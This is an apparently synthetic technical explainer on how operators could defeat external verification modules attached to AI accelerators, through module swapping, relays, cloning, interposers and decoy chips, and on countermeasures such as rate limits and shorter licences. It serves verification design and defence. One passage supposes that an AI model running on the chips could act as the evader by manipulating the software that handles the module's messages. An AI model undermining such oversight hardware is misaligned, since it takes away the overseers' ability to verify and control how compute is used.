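# Module Swapping, Cloning and Relay Attacks on External AI Chip Verification

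## External verification modules and four ways to break their link to a chip

An external verification module is a separate, tamper-protected device attached to an AI accelerator, either to report on the accelerator's use or to authorise it to run. An accelerator is a chip, such as a data-centre GPU, that does the heavy computation of training and running AI models. The idea of external modules comes mostly from work on international AI agreements. In these agreements, an operator owns and physically holds the accelerators, and a verifier, such as a treaty body or a rival state, wants evidence of how they are used. The module supplies this evidence as signed messages, which the verifier can rely on only if they are about the chip they seem to be about.

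No state has yet entered an agreement that depends on such devices. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates metering computation, whether by logic on the chip or by a processor beside it, as still needing research and development, which on Ansari's scale means it is technically plausible but has no working prototypes. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and found that four include verification devices outside the chip as well as verification on the chip.

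### Why not rely on the chip itself

Accelerators already have security features such as secure boot, which lets a chip run only firmware signed by its maker. A verifier could build on these features by having the chip sign statements about its own work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that on-chip features give a direct view of the chip's code and data, while an outside device has to infer the chip's behaviour from measurements. Inference leaves room for error and cheating. They think on-chip verification could eventually have the smallest margins of error of any method they examined.

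The verifier then has to trust whoever designed and manufactured the chip, which is hard between countries such as the United States and China. The buyer may also worry about being tracked. In *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, a Hebrew-language report on the news site ynet, Kahan (2026) cites a US congressman who says Nvidia's representatives privately admitted that the company can track the location of its AI chips, contrary to its public position. This is one politician's account of closed conversations, but a state that buys the chips can't easily check it, and legislation now under way in Washington would require tracking anyway.

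Baker and colleagues call the security record mixed at best. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that held a high certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities during 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing (running a workload so that even the machine's owner cannot read it) and for the hardware root of trust beneath it. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a flaw in finished silicon, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

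A separate device avoids some of these problems. Its designers can put security ahead of speed, the parties can replace it without scrapping the accelerator, and it can be simple enough for both sides to vet. Baker and colleagues suggest a single open-source design for all parties, physical scans of the finished devices, tear-downs of a random sample, and strict limits on what each device may transmit. But their interviews suggest caution, because one hardware security expert told them that whenever researchers had got hold of a dedicated security module, they had broken its guarantees.

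Unlike an external module, security logic on the chip itself has no link to attack. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" through the accelerator, each checking signed permissions before the chip may run. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. An operator cannot unplug a block and move it to another chip. But the blocks must be designed into the chip from the start, and the verifier must rely on the chip's maker.

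Some designs do without a trusted processor beside each chip and rely instead on monitoring or securing the building around the chips. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose tapping every wire between a cluster and the outside world and committing cryptographically to all the data that passes. The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* makes guards, access controls and inspection of the wiring a prerequisite.

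### The flexHEG proposal and its attachment points

The most developed proposal for such a device is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. David "davidad" Dalrymple came up with the original concept, and Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) set out a first full design in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. That interim report also mentions a proof of concept under construction from off-the-shelf parts, at less than $5,000 per unit. Its builders did not intend it to meet the full security requirements.

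The design combines a small auxiliary computer, called the guarantee processor, with a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor monitors the accelerator and checks its work against agreed rules, while the enclosure protects the hardware from physical interference. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the enclosure holds the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor. An attempt to open it wipes the private key that signs the device's statements, and could also destroy the accelerator by blowing microscopic fuses. The whole design would be open source so that rival states could inspect it.

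When the processor and accelerator share one enclosure, an operator has to break into it to reach the link between them. But Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that new accelerators with this hardware built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips at the frontier, counting from when the manufacturer starts work. They therefore also consider retrofitting, and three of their options amount to an external module.

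One such module is a card in a PCIe slot, the standard connection for cards and drives inside a server. Trays in Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators, have eight slots for PCIe drives, some of which may be free. Nvidia also lets third-party devices read directly from the accelerator's high-bandwidth memory, which holds a model's weights during a run, so a card could sample the work directly. However, those reads pass through several other components, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker may be able to fake them. Nvidia's current confidential computing mode blocks such reads.

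A replacement network card has a better position, because data moving between servers has to go through it. Amazon already fits its own network cards in NVL72 systems, which suggests that such a swap is practical. The rack has one of these cards for each accelerator, which would suit a design with one module per chip. However, traffic among the rack's 72 accelerators runs over separate links and never reaches the card. Large cloud companies also have their own network hardware and protocols, which would be costly to replace.

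The last candidate is the server management module, a plug-in board that handles housekeeping such as power monitoring and has an industry standard called DC-SCM. Changing it would disrupt very little, since the accelerator's performance hardly depends on it. It also already has access to power readings. But it sits off the main data path, so Petrie and Aarne expect its readings to be easier to spoof. A management module also normally serves a whole server board, which may carry several accelerators.

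Petrie and Aarne warn that all retrofitted hardware may be easier for an attacker to decouple from the accelerator than integrated hardware. The management module is a separate board so that technicians can replace it without replacing the motherboard, which also makes it easier for a cheating operator to replace. As a defence, Petrie and Aarne suggest a secure enclosure that can itself be retrofitted around the module and accelerator. Petrie and colleagues, writing about military equipment such as drones, call it "a very difficult problem" to ensure that nobody can swap the device out during a conflict. A data centre is easier to inspect than a drone, but the operator still has long periods of unsupervised access to the chips and modules.

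### One challenge and one answer

Suppose a verifier wants to know that a particular accelerator, A, is under verification. At enrolment, the step at which the parties first identify a module and an accelerator and pair them, the verifier recorded that module M belongs with A and noted M's public key. The matching private key stays inside M. From then on a check goes like this:

1. The verifier sends M a nonce, a random number for one use only.
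2. M joins the nonce to a short report, containing its own identity and its readings from A, and signs the two together with its private key.
3. The verifier uses the public key to check the signature, and confirms that the nonce is the one it just sent.

In symbols, with *k* for the private key and *p* for the public key:

signature = Sign(*k*, nonce + report)

Verify(*p*, nonce + report, signature) = true or false

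A signature is a number that only a holder of *k* can feasibly compute but anyone with *p* can check. Changing a single digit of the report makes the check fail. The nonce stops the operator from recording a good answer and replaying it later. A device's signed report of its own identity and state is called an attestation.

A passed check shows that something with access to *k* signed this report after the verifier chose the nonce. On its own, it shows nothing about A, because only the readings in the message depend on A, and they reached M over a link the operator can access.

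When the module's job is to authorise the accelerator, the signed message is a licence to run for a set time or amount of work. The accelerator can send the nonce, receive a signed licence from the module, and check it before continuing. Petrie (2024) argued in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* that existing chips with fairly common security features could support licensing within a year through a firmware update. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that, besides the signature, a licence should contain a serial number that only goes up, to prevent reuse on the same chip, and a device ID, to prevent use on a different one.

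For that last safeguard, O'Gara and colleagues assume an unalterable ID inside the accelerator. If only the module has a trustworthy ID, the licence names the module, and any accelerator connected to it may benefit. A licence is also ineffective unless the accelerator stops without one. Firmware licensing again relies on the chip's maker for this, since firmware updates need the maker's signature.

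### A running example

The example used here is a hypothetical operator with 100,000 accelerators, one module attached to each, and one licence per accelerator every 24 hours. That size is realistic, since O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 H100s as typical for training a frontier system. The operator would have about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide, using figures from the research group Epoch AI.

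The modules would issue 100,000 licences a day, or a little more than one per second on average. Staff would also have frequent, innocent reasons to handle the hardware. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training run for its Llama 3 model, which used 16,000 H100s and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, the example would have about 54 interruptions a day. Not every interruption means opening a server, but a verifier could hardly treat every opened server as an attack.

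In normal operation, the verifier counts 100,000 valid signatures a day and concludes that 100,000 known accelerators are under verification. There are four ways this conclusion can be false even when all the signatures are valid.

### Swapping, relaying, cloning and interposing

Module swapping means using one genuine module in turn for several accelerators. The operator in the example might have an extra accelerator, B, that the verifier doesn't know about. The operator uses module M to get a licence for A, moves M to B to get another, and then returns it to A. Every signature is genuine, M's key is still secret, and nobody has opened its casing, but the assumption that M stays with A has failed. The exchange is quick and the licence lasts a day, so M is free most of the time. Swapping can also make reports false if the operator connects M to an idle chip while A does forbidden work.

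In a relay attack, the operator forwards the challenge from A's location to a genuine module elsewhere, then passes the answer back as if it were local. The nonce does not prevent this, because the distant module gives a fresh answer to each fresh challenge. The signature does not prevent it either, because it covers a message's content and not its route. A relay adds some delay and needs the genuine module to be available each time. But the operator does not have to move any hardware, and the accelerator that benefits could be in a different building or country from the module.

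Cloning lets the operator do without the genuine module altogether. The operator copies M's secret key, or the physical characteristics that serve as its identity, so that a second device can pass as M. The verifier checks for possession of *k*, which the copy has. O'Gara and colleagues describe the same weakness in schemes that locate chips by challenge and response, where an owner who can read a chip's key can load it onto another chip elsewhere and answer from there. Cloning is probably the hardest of the four attacks to begin, because the operator must defeat the module's tamper protection. Petrie and Aarne nevertheless think that state attackers can likely compromise the best enclosures now available, though they find the cost per device difficult to estimate. Once the operator has extracted the key, they can make more copies without breaking into the module again.

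An interposer is a device inserted on a link to read, block or change what passes through it. Using one is the hardware form of a man-in-the-middle attack. The verifier can be deceived even if M is genuine, unique, in the right place and connected to the right accelerator. If A is training a prohibited model, the interposer can feed M the readings of a chip at rest, and M then signs a false report with a valid key. An interposer could also block a command to stop A, or pass A's licence to B. How much it can do depends on where the module is attached. A module on the accelerator's main data path is harder to deceive than one that only takes readings from outside that path. The module's casing does not protect against an interposer, which sits outside it.

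## Deciding what the module must prove, and against whom

The example verifier's conclusion that 100,000 known accelerators are under verification rests on several separate claims, and a design can secure one without securing the others. So before choosing countermeasures, a designer has to decide which claim the agreement needs, what kind of evader it must hold against, and how much the accelerator can help.

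### Three claims of rising strength

Call X the accelerator that an answer should be about. The verifier might want to establish any of these:

- Genuineness: the answer came from inside a module that the verifier enrolled.
- Attachment: that module was connected to X when it answered.
- Visibility: everything X computed over a stated period reached that module unaltered.

A signed answer to a nonce is evidence only that the module is genuine, and only if its key is still secret. *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* (Parno, 2008) describes this limitation in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a cheap security chip in many computers that attests to the software they run. The manufacturer's certificate guarantees that a key belongs to a real TPM, but doesn't identify the machine that TPM is in. Malware can therefore relay a user's challenge to a TPM in another machine, which Parno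 called a cuckoo attack.

Parno located the flaw with predicate logic. Write On(*t*, *c*) for "TPM *t* is in computer *c*", and CompSaysOn(*c*, *t*) for "computer *c* reports that *t* is in it". A user who doesn't know the local TPM's key has to rely on the rule

CompSaysOn(*c*, *t*) → On(*t*, *c*)

and an infected computer can report anything. With this rule Parno derived a contradiction, in which the same computer is both trusted and untrusted. The repair is to replace the computer's report with something better, either a hard-wired channel to the TPM or a trusted person's statement of which TPM is in which machine. For an external module, enrolment supplies such a statement. But it is only good for the day of enrolment, because the operator can move the module an hour later.

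The same questions come up for any device built from several parts that each attest to themselves. *Taxonomy of Composite Attesters* (Richardson, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, says a verifier should consider whether it trusts the assessment of each part, whether the part is properly connected, and whether the number of parts is right. Its example is a car with self-attesting wheels, where three good wheels are not enough to make the car trustworthy and a fifth is fine if it is in the spare holder. The draft does not yet settle how to bind the parts' evidence together.

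Visibility is the hardest claim to support. Firmware in a PCIe device controls access to its memory and, as Richardson and colleagues warn, can show the other side whatever it expects to see. Petrie and Aarne give the H100's data rates as about 3 terabytes per second to its memory, 900 gigabytes per second to neighbouring accelerators, and 128 gigabytes per second over PCIe, so a module watching only the PCIe traffic would miss most of the data. It couldn't store all the PCIe traffic either, since at 100 gigabytes per second a one-terabyte drive fills in ten seconds. Baker and colleagues expect such devices to need random sampling or processing on the fly. A visibility claim will therefore usually be statistical, meaning that a violation above a certain size would probably have been detected.

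If an agreement only requires the module to issue licences, attachment is enough, because each licence only has to serve one known chip. If the module must also report what the chip did, the agreement needs visibility as well.

| What the operator does | Genuineness | Attachment | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module swapping | Holds | Fails while the module is away | Fails while the module is away |
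| Relay | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Cloning | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Interposer | Holds | Holds, though not directly | Fails |
| Decoy | Holds | Holds | Holds |

### The decoy case

In the decoy case, the operator leaves module M on accelerator A, tampers with nothing, and gives A only permitted work. The operator runs the prohibited job on B, the undeclared accelerator, which has no module. All three claims about A are true, but the verifier wrongly infers from A's permitted work that the operator is complying.

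No improvement to the link between M and A can fix this. Baker and colleagues therefore treat undeclared clusters as a separate problem from undeclared work on known clusters. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, list stockpiles of unequipped chips among the main ways to get around their system, and propose a registry backed by random inspections of chips, data centres and chip factories. They think the registry would be unnecessary only if the devices were perfectly tamper-proof and could always block violations, and if nobody was worried about unequipped chips. None of these conditions is likely to be met at the start.

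B could also be in the same cluster as A. Baker and colleagues describe a cluster that mixes compliant chips with others that exchange data without logging it. They suggest that compliant chips require a certificate from each neighbour, or that the controlling processor list the identity of every chip in its records. Petrie and Aarne would have their guarantee processors encrypt the traffic so that only approved devices can read it, which would shut B out of a job that A is working on. Encryption wouldn't affect a separate cluster made up entirely of unregistered chips.

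The decoy case also limits how much link security is worth paying for. Once defeating the link costs more than acquiring and hiding an unregistered accelerator, a rational operator will hide an accelerator instead. Past that point, the verifier gains more from looking for hidden chips than from strengthening the link.

### The operator holds both ends

Most relay attacks have a victim who would want to know about the attack. Parno's model assumes that a user who wants a safe computer can vouch for its physical condition, or trusts someone who can. More recent work on trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected areas of a processor that can attest to their contents, makes similar assumptions. *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers an attacker who combines a genuine attestation from a machine they possess with certificates published by a reputable organisation, so that real credentials from two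 machines appear to come from the same machine. It excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) considers a dishonest host that forwards requests to an honest machine elsewhere, and it also assumes the attacker has no physical access.

An evading operator has physical access to everything. The apparent victim, the accelerator that receives the relayed answer, belongs to the operator, who set up the relay and benefits from it. Research on distance bounding names frauds according to who colludes with whom. Nobody at the site will report a suspicious delay or an odd cable. The operator can rehearse on its own hardware for months and install equipment at both ends. Cutting the network connection doesn't solve the problem because, as Parno pointed out, an attacker who physically holds a TPM can extract its key and load it into software on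 the local machine.

Many existing defences are therefore a poor fit. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025), on identifying protected machines during cyber-conflict, notes that current answers to cuckoo attacks require the verifier to have physical control of the device, for instance by being close to it, and the other side to cooperate actively. An inspector might have physical control for an afternoon, but the operator will cooperate only as far as it has to. Commercial products don't fill the gap either. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia did not claim that its confidential computing would withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

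The verifier should therefore give no weight to anything the operator could have altered, including server software, cabling, clocks and maintenance records. That leaves evidence from inside the module, from inside the accelerator if its secrets are safe there, and from inspections or equipment that the verifier controls.

### Covert and overt evaders

A covert evader tries to break the rules while appearing to keep them, whereas an overt evader no longer cares about appearing to comply. Petrie and Aarne link the type of evader to how the hardware is used. Under domestic regulation, they expect a company to cheat covertly, using only a few trusted employees to limit the risk of whistleblowers, and tampering with few enough devices that it could report them as lost. Their precedent is Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which involved dozens of employees. A state cheating on a verification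 treaty would also act covertly, but it could assign hundreds of specialists and might have planted a weakness while helping to design the device. If the hardware enforces a treaty, the state might openly renounce the treaty and put thousands of experts to work on disabling the devices.

Against a covert evader, it can be enough that tampering leaves traces. Ansari argues for this standard over absolute tamper-proofing, by analogy with International Atomic Energy Agency inspections. Evasion is easier to catch at larger scale. Aarne and Petrie calculate that testing one finished device in a thousand would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised ones. By the same arithmetic, the chance for a batch of 10,000 is above 99.9%, if the test always recognises a compromised device.

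But the attacks have to leave traces that can be found. Swapping and relaying don't damage the module's casing, so an intact casing is no evidence against them. To deter these attacks, the seals or cameras also have to cover the connection between the module and the accelerator.

An overt evader can ignore the seals and unplug every module. In the running example, the verifier would know within a day, which may be all a verification agreement requires. But the accelerators would keep running unless something built into them stops them. For promises about future use, Petrie and Aarne therefore want the enclosure to permanently disable the accelerator if anyone breaks in. One of their options is a bank of capacitors that burns out the chip, which could be retrofitted.

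The designer also needs to decide how many misused chips to tolerate. Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more. The main opponent in that paper is a clandestine non-state project with $1 billion, and the harder one is a state acting openly. The project's budget works out to $100,000 per chip for 10,000 chips, more than three times the $30,000 assumed earlier for an H100. Such a project could afford an attack that costs as much as the chip.

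For the example operator, 10,000 accelerators is a tenth of the fleet, and that may be too generous. Petrie and Aarne note that DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 accelerators in 56 days. The right number depends on the rule being enforced. Aarne and Petrie think that evading limits on AI development takes many compromised chips, that a few are enough for some violations in fine-tuning or deployment, and that one may be enough to steal a powerful model.

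The evader could also be the AI model running on the chips. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) criticises earlier governance proposals for overlooking this possibility and guarding only against unauthorised people. Such a model might manipulate the software that handles the module's messages, but it would need human help to move the module.

### Three kinds of accelerator

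Some countermeasures can be used with any accelerator, including caps on how many answers a module may give, seals, cameras, inspections, and outside measurements such as power draw. Stronger countermeasures depend on what is inside the chip.

A keyless accelerator has no secret that the module can use. It may be too old to have a key, or the parties may not trust the key it has. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) expects chips that predate any attestation capability to stay in service for a substantial transition period, so a near-term agreement will have to deal with them. The module can only recognise such a chip by its physical behaviour or by labels and serial numbers, which an operator can fake. Attachment then depends mostly on physical security. Petrie and Aarne think that the seals and round-the-clock cameras used for nuclear materials would be fairly simple to adapt. Some Cold War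 seals could apparently be broken, but breaking seals across a large part of a data centre without detection would be hard.

A keyed accelerator, A, can sign a challenge with an identity key from its maker, which lets the module check that the response came from A's key. An unknown chip, B, can't produce that signature itself. But A could sit idle and answer the identity checks while B does the work, so the key has to protect the rest of the traffic as well. *PRA-TLS* (2026) ties two protected programs to one machine by having them derive the same key from the hardware they share. One encrypts the verifier's nonce and the other has to decrypt it, which fails if an attacker has forwarded the request to a different machine. A module and an accelerator are separate devices with no such common hardware, so someone would have to install a shared key.

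A gated accelerator does not run without the module's response. In Petrie's off-switch design, each security block keeps a usage allowance that starts at zero at power-on, rises with each valid licence, and falls by one with each authorised operation. When the allowance is zero, the block halts its part of the chip. The main version stores only the authoriser's public key, so the chip contains no secret that would be useful to an attacker.

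Gating alone doesn't prove that the module is attached to the accelerator. Petrie's authoriser can be anywhere in the world, and the design treats everything outside the block as untrusted, including whatever carries the licence. If a module were the authoriser, the same check would accept a licence relayed from a genuine module in another building. To rule that out, the accelerator needs a secret shared with its own module, a strict time limit on the reply, or both.

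| Countermeasure | Keyless | Keyed | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator signs the module's challenge | No | Yes | If it also has an identity key |
| Per-pair key | No | If the firmware allows it | If designed in |
| Precise timing between module and accelerator | No | Unlikely without new hardware | If designed in |
| Accelerator stops without the module | No | No | Yes |

### Requirements for a reviewer to check

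1. The design states which claim it supports (genuineness, attachment or visibility) and for what period. A check that takes one second a day says little about the rest of the day.
2. It names the evader, covert or overt, with a budget and the number of compromised chips that the agreement can tolerate.
3. It still works if the operator controls the server software, the cables and the surroundings of both devices.
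4. For each of the four attacks, it identifies the countermeasure that defeats it and estimates the cost of overcoming that countermeasure, both for the first chip and for each one after it.
5. It ties each answer to a particular accelerator and connection as well as to a fresh nonce. IETF's *SEAT Use Cases* (2026) lists binding evidence to the specific connection as a security goal, because it prevents an attacker from presenting valid evidence from another one.
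6. Every countermeasure is one that the accelerators actually in use can support.
7. Extracting the secrets of one module doesn't let the operator imitate any other.
8. It specifies what happens when an answer fails to arrive, how soon, and whether the accelerator stops or the verifier investigates.
9. Some separate method counts the operator's accelerators and looks for unregistered ones.

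## Limiting how many chips one module can serve

Module swapping is the easiest of the four attacks to start, because the operator doesn't have to steal keys or open casings. The number of chips one module can serve depends on how long a licence lasts and how quickly the operator can move the module. A designer can limit that number with shorter licences, rate limits and simultaneous challenges. These limits matter most when the module and accelerator don't share a per-pair key, because the module will then license any accelerator it is connected to.

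### The payoff from taking turns

Let *T* be the time a licence lasts, and *t* the time it takes to move the module to the next accelerator and complete one exchange. Every accelerator needs a new licence once per *T*, and in that time the module can complete *T*/*t* exchanges. The number of accelerators it can keep running is therefore

*N* = *T* / *t*, rounded down.

The running example uses 24-hour licences, so *T* is 86,400 seconds. If a technician needs five minutes per swap, *t* is 300 seconds and one module can serve 288 accelerators. If the operator instead wires the module to an electronic switch that takes one second per accelerator, the module can serve 86,400.

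One of the 288 accelerators is the module's own registered one, which leaves 287 hidden. The example operator would need to misuse only 35 of its 100,000 modules to run 10,000 hidden accelerators, the scale that Petrie's off-switch design is meant to prevent.

Swapping modules by hand is hard to keep secret, though. Each hidden accelerator takes five minutes of work a day, so 10,000 of them would take 833 hours a day, or about 104 eight-hour shifts. That would require far more people than the few trusted employees a covert company could use. The electronic switch removes the labour and most of the witnesses, so a designer should assume that an attacker will use it.

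A module that only reports has the same weakness, with *T* as the time between checks. If the verifier asks for one signed report a day, the module is free to serve other chips for the rest of the day.

### What shorter licences change

Since *N* is proportional to *T*, halving the licence period halves the number of chips one module can serve. It also doubles the number of renewals, any of which can fail. The last column of the table below assumes that one renewal in a million fails and stops its accelerator.

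| Licence length | Accelerators per module, five-minute swap | Accelerators per module, one-second switch | Failed renewals a day, 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 288 | 86,400 | 0.1 |
| 1 hour | 12 | 3,600 | 2.4 |
| 10 minutes | 2 | 600 | 14 |
| 1 minute | 1 (its own) | 60 | 144 |
| 2 seconds | 1 (its own) | 2 | 4,320 |

Licences that last a few minutes make manual swapping pointless but do little against a switch. Licences short enough to work against a switch cause far more renewal failures than the 54 hardware interruptions a day that the example operator already has. One stopped accelerator can also hold up a large training job, because the others wait for its results.

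The licence length also sets how long a technician has to replace a dead module before its accelerator stops. Petrie suggests licences valid for days, to leave time to restore a lost network connection. A module beside the accelerator doesn't need the network if it can issue licences on its own, but someone still has to notice when it fails and replace it.

Nvidia already leases licences for its virtual GPU software, which divides a GPU among several virtual machines, and its documentation gives an idea of the work this takes. To keep customers running when a licence server fails, Nvidia offers clusters of two to nine servers that monitor each other. According to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, a machine that can't get a licence still starts at full capability, slows down after 20 minutes, and loses CUDA, the platform for general computing on Nvidia's chips, only after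 24 hours.

A grace period is sensible for paying customers, but for a verifier it makes the licence longer. If every one-hour licence came with 24 hours of grace, *T* would be 25 hours, and a hand-swapped module could serve 300 accelerators instead of 12.

Stored licences have the same effect. Petrie's firmware design would ideally let a chip hold several licences so that it doesn't stop unnecessarily. If each chip held seven daily licences, a module moved by hand would need to visit it only once a week and could serve 2,016 accelerators. To address stockpiling, Petrie proposes making the chip attest that it has used its old licences before it gets new ones.

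A chip's limited memory can force licences to last a long time. To reject used licences, the firmware design needs a counter that only goes up, and Petrie thinks existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare one-way memory bits for it. If a chip has 100 bits and uses one per licence, each licence would have to last 18 days to cover a five-year life, which is long enough for a hand-swapped module to serve more than 5,000 accelerators. Petrie's later off-switch design avoids the problem by having the chip generate a new random nonce for every licence, so the chip doesn't have to keep track of old licences.

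### Rate limits

A rate limit, enforced inside the module, caps how many licences the module may issue in a given time, so the operator's speed doesn't matter. A module that issues one licence a day can serve only one accelerator, even if it is wired to a switch that could reach 86,400.

The cap has to be a little looser in practice because accelerators restart and operators want to renew before the old licence runs out. Suppose the designer allows 1.2 licences a day per module, or one every 20 hours. Five modules can then license six accelerators. At that rate, 100,000 modules can issue 120,000 licences a day, but the registered accelerators need only 100,000. The rest could run 20,000 hidden accelerators, twice Petrie's threshold.

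Slack grows with fleet size, so a cap that is tight enough for a small operator may be far too loose for a large one. The cap has to be under 1.1 to keep the example operator below 10,000 hidden accelerators, and about 1.02 to keep it below the 2,048 that DeepSeek used for V3.

The module can stamp each licence with a start and end time, and never issue two that overlap. An operator can then renew early, collecting tomorrow's licence today, without gaining extra running time. This needs a trustworthy clock in the accelerator as well as in the module.

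*Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz et al., 2026) analyses the economics of such caps for online services that require a resource, like a phone number, for each account. If the resource costs *K* and each account costs a further *c*, sharing the resource among *m* accounts reduces the cost per account from *K* + *c* to *K*/*m* + *c*. A low enough cap on sharing removes this saving without raising the cost for someone who needs only one account. The model excludes using a resource for one account after another. But accelerators that take turns with a module all hold valid licences at once, so the formula still applies within one licence period.

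Loosening a cap can make an attack cheaper, as it did for Tor, an anonymity network run by volunteers. In 2023 Tor raised the number of servers that may share one internet address from two to eight. Maleki and colleagues calculate that an attacker who wanted a quarter of the network's directory positions would then need 118 addresses instead of 469. The attack became 8% to 72% cheaper, depending on how the price of an address compares with the cost of running a server.

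The same formula suggests that the price of modules is a weak deterrent. At $30,000 for an accelerator and $5,000 for a module, sharing one module among 288 accelerators cuts the cost per accelerator, including its share of the module, from $35,000 to about $30,017, a saving of 14%. A cap works because modules are scarce. The verifier decides how many to enrol, and an operator can't buy more on the open market.

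### Where the slack comes from

Restarts are the most awkward source of extra licence demand. In both of Petrie's designs, a chip that loses power loses the rest of its licence and needs a new one. If only the faulty accelerator loses power, the example operator needs about 54 extra licences a day, which is negligible. But if staff had power-cycled the whole job after every interruption in Meta's Llama 3 run, which had 8.6 a day, each accelerator would have needed almost ten licences a day. A daily cap of ten per accelerator would leave the example operator 900,000 spare licences on a day without restarts.

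The operator can avoid most of this by restarting the software without cutting the power. The chip could also keep its remaining allowance through a power cut, though Petrie notes that this requires rewritable memory that nobody outside the chip can alter. A third option is to set the cap at one and have the verifier approve each extra licence. The slack then roughly equals the number of real restarts, but a restarted accelerator has to wait for approval.

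Spare modules add to the total if they can issue licences while in storage. Each spare should stay inactive until the verifier activates it and retires the module it replaces.

When a registered accelerator is switched off or under repair, the operator can use its module for one hidden accelerator. The number of accelerators running still doesn't exceed the number registered, so an agreement that only limits total computing power still works, but one that depends on knowing which chips are running, and where, fails.

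Rate limits also depend on clocks. If the operator can make a module's clock run 1% fast, the module issues 1% more licences, and if the accelerator's clock runs 1% slow, each licence lasts 1% longer. Petrie and Aarne list a reliable real-time clock among the requirements for their guarantee processor. The module must also remember its count when it loses power, or the operator could reset the count by unplugging it.

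Comparing the clock with an outside one limits how much time an operator can gain. Nvidia's *NLS client fails to acquire a license*, a support note from February 2026, explains that its servers refuse a licence when the client's and server's clocks differ by more than ten minutes, to prevent problems from clocks being wound back. A similar check against the verifier's clock would let an operator gain ten minutes only once, instead of a little every day. The check can also block honest users. The note lists a computer's failure to adjust for daylight saving time as a common cause of refusals.

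With some illustrative assumptions, the example operator's slack adds up as follows.

| Source | Assumption | Spare licences a day |
|---|---|---|
| Loose cap | 1.2 licences per module per day | 20,000 |
| Idle accelerators | 5% switched off | 5,000 |
| Spare modules | 1,000 active in storage | 1,200 |
| Clock manipulation | Module clocks run 1% fast | 1,200 |

Honest restarts would use 54 of these 27,400 licences. Most of the rest are due to the loose cap, so a designer should start by tightening it.

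### How limits have worked on phones and computers

The best-documented case of many users sharing one genuine device's credentials is Beeper, a messaging app that gave people without Apple devices access to Apple's iMessage. To register a user, Beeper had to send Apple identifying "registration data" from a real Mac, which it supplied from its own fleet of Macs. In December 2023, after two weeks of unreliable service, Beeper explained that thousands of users were on the same registration data, which had made it an easy target for Apple.

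The data indicated only that a Mac was available at registration. Sharing worked because the data was evidence of genuineness but not of attachment, in the terms used earlier.

Beeper then asked users to supply data from their own Mac or a friend's. In its tests, 10 to 20 people could safely share one Mac's data, which needed renewing roughly once a week or once a month. Only one user of its Android app could use a code from an iPhone at a time, and a second user would break the first one's connection.

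Apple may not have set the tolerance for Macs deliberately. *Apple Cracks Down on Macs Being Used as Beeper Mini Proxies* (iDrop News) notes that each Apple device normally makes its own registration, so two devices should never share one. The article suggests that sharing among 20 had worked only because Apple had no earlier reason to restrict it.

Apple then banned some users' genuine Macs from iMessage. Beeper verified reports from 30 affected users, according to Android Central's *Beeper drops iMessage integration after Apple bans linked Macs*. Apple Support gave "spam" as the reason. Apple lifted the bans within two days of attention from the *New York Times*, according to PhoneArena's *Beeper halts iMessage integration after reported user bans on Macs*. Beeper still stopped accepting new iMessage connections on January 29, 2024.

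Apple made the devices, ran the servers and saw every registration, so it could easily spot thousands of users sharing one set of registration data. Moderate sharing was harder to act on without punishing real customers. A verifier that tolerates moderate sharing would face the same difficulty, although the comparison isn't exact because registration data could be copied, while a module's key stays inside the module.

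Apple and Google also give app developers tools to detect when one device answers for many. Apple's *Assessing fraud risk* describes an attack in which a single compromised device serves many subscribers, and offers developers an approximate count of the keys attested for a device over the past 30 days. Reinstalling an app or restoring a backup raises the count, so developers must work out for themselves what count is normal. Apple's developer session *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) still recommended the metric for spotting a compromised device that acts as a broker.

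Google's *Integrity verdicts* sorts devices into levels by how many integrity checks an app has requested on them in the last hour. For standard requests, the lowest level is ten or fewer and the highest is more than 50. If an honest copy of an app makes one request an hour, a device could also answer for nine others and stay at the lowest level.

These tools flag suspicious devices after the event, and their thresholds have to be generous because people use their phones differently. Accelerators in a data centre are much more uniform, and their modules can refuse requests over the limit, so a verifier should be able to set far tighter limits.

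### Allowances counted in operations

A licence can permit an amount of work instead of a number of hours. In Petrie's off-switch design, each operation uses up part of the chip's usage allowance, so the chip doesn't need a clock to enforce the limit. The allowance disappears when the power goes off, so an operator can't load an allowance onto a chip at one site and then ship the chip to another site to use it.

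Counting work does not by itself stop swapping. If a licence permits *W* operations and the chip performs *s* per second, the chip needs a new licence every *W*/*s* seconds, and

*N* = *W* / (*s* × *t*).

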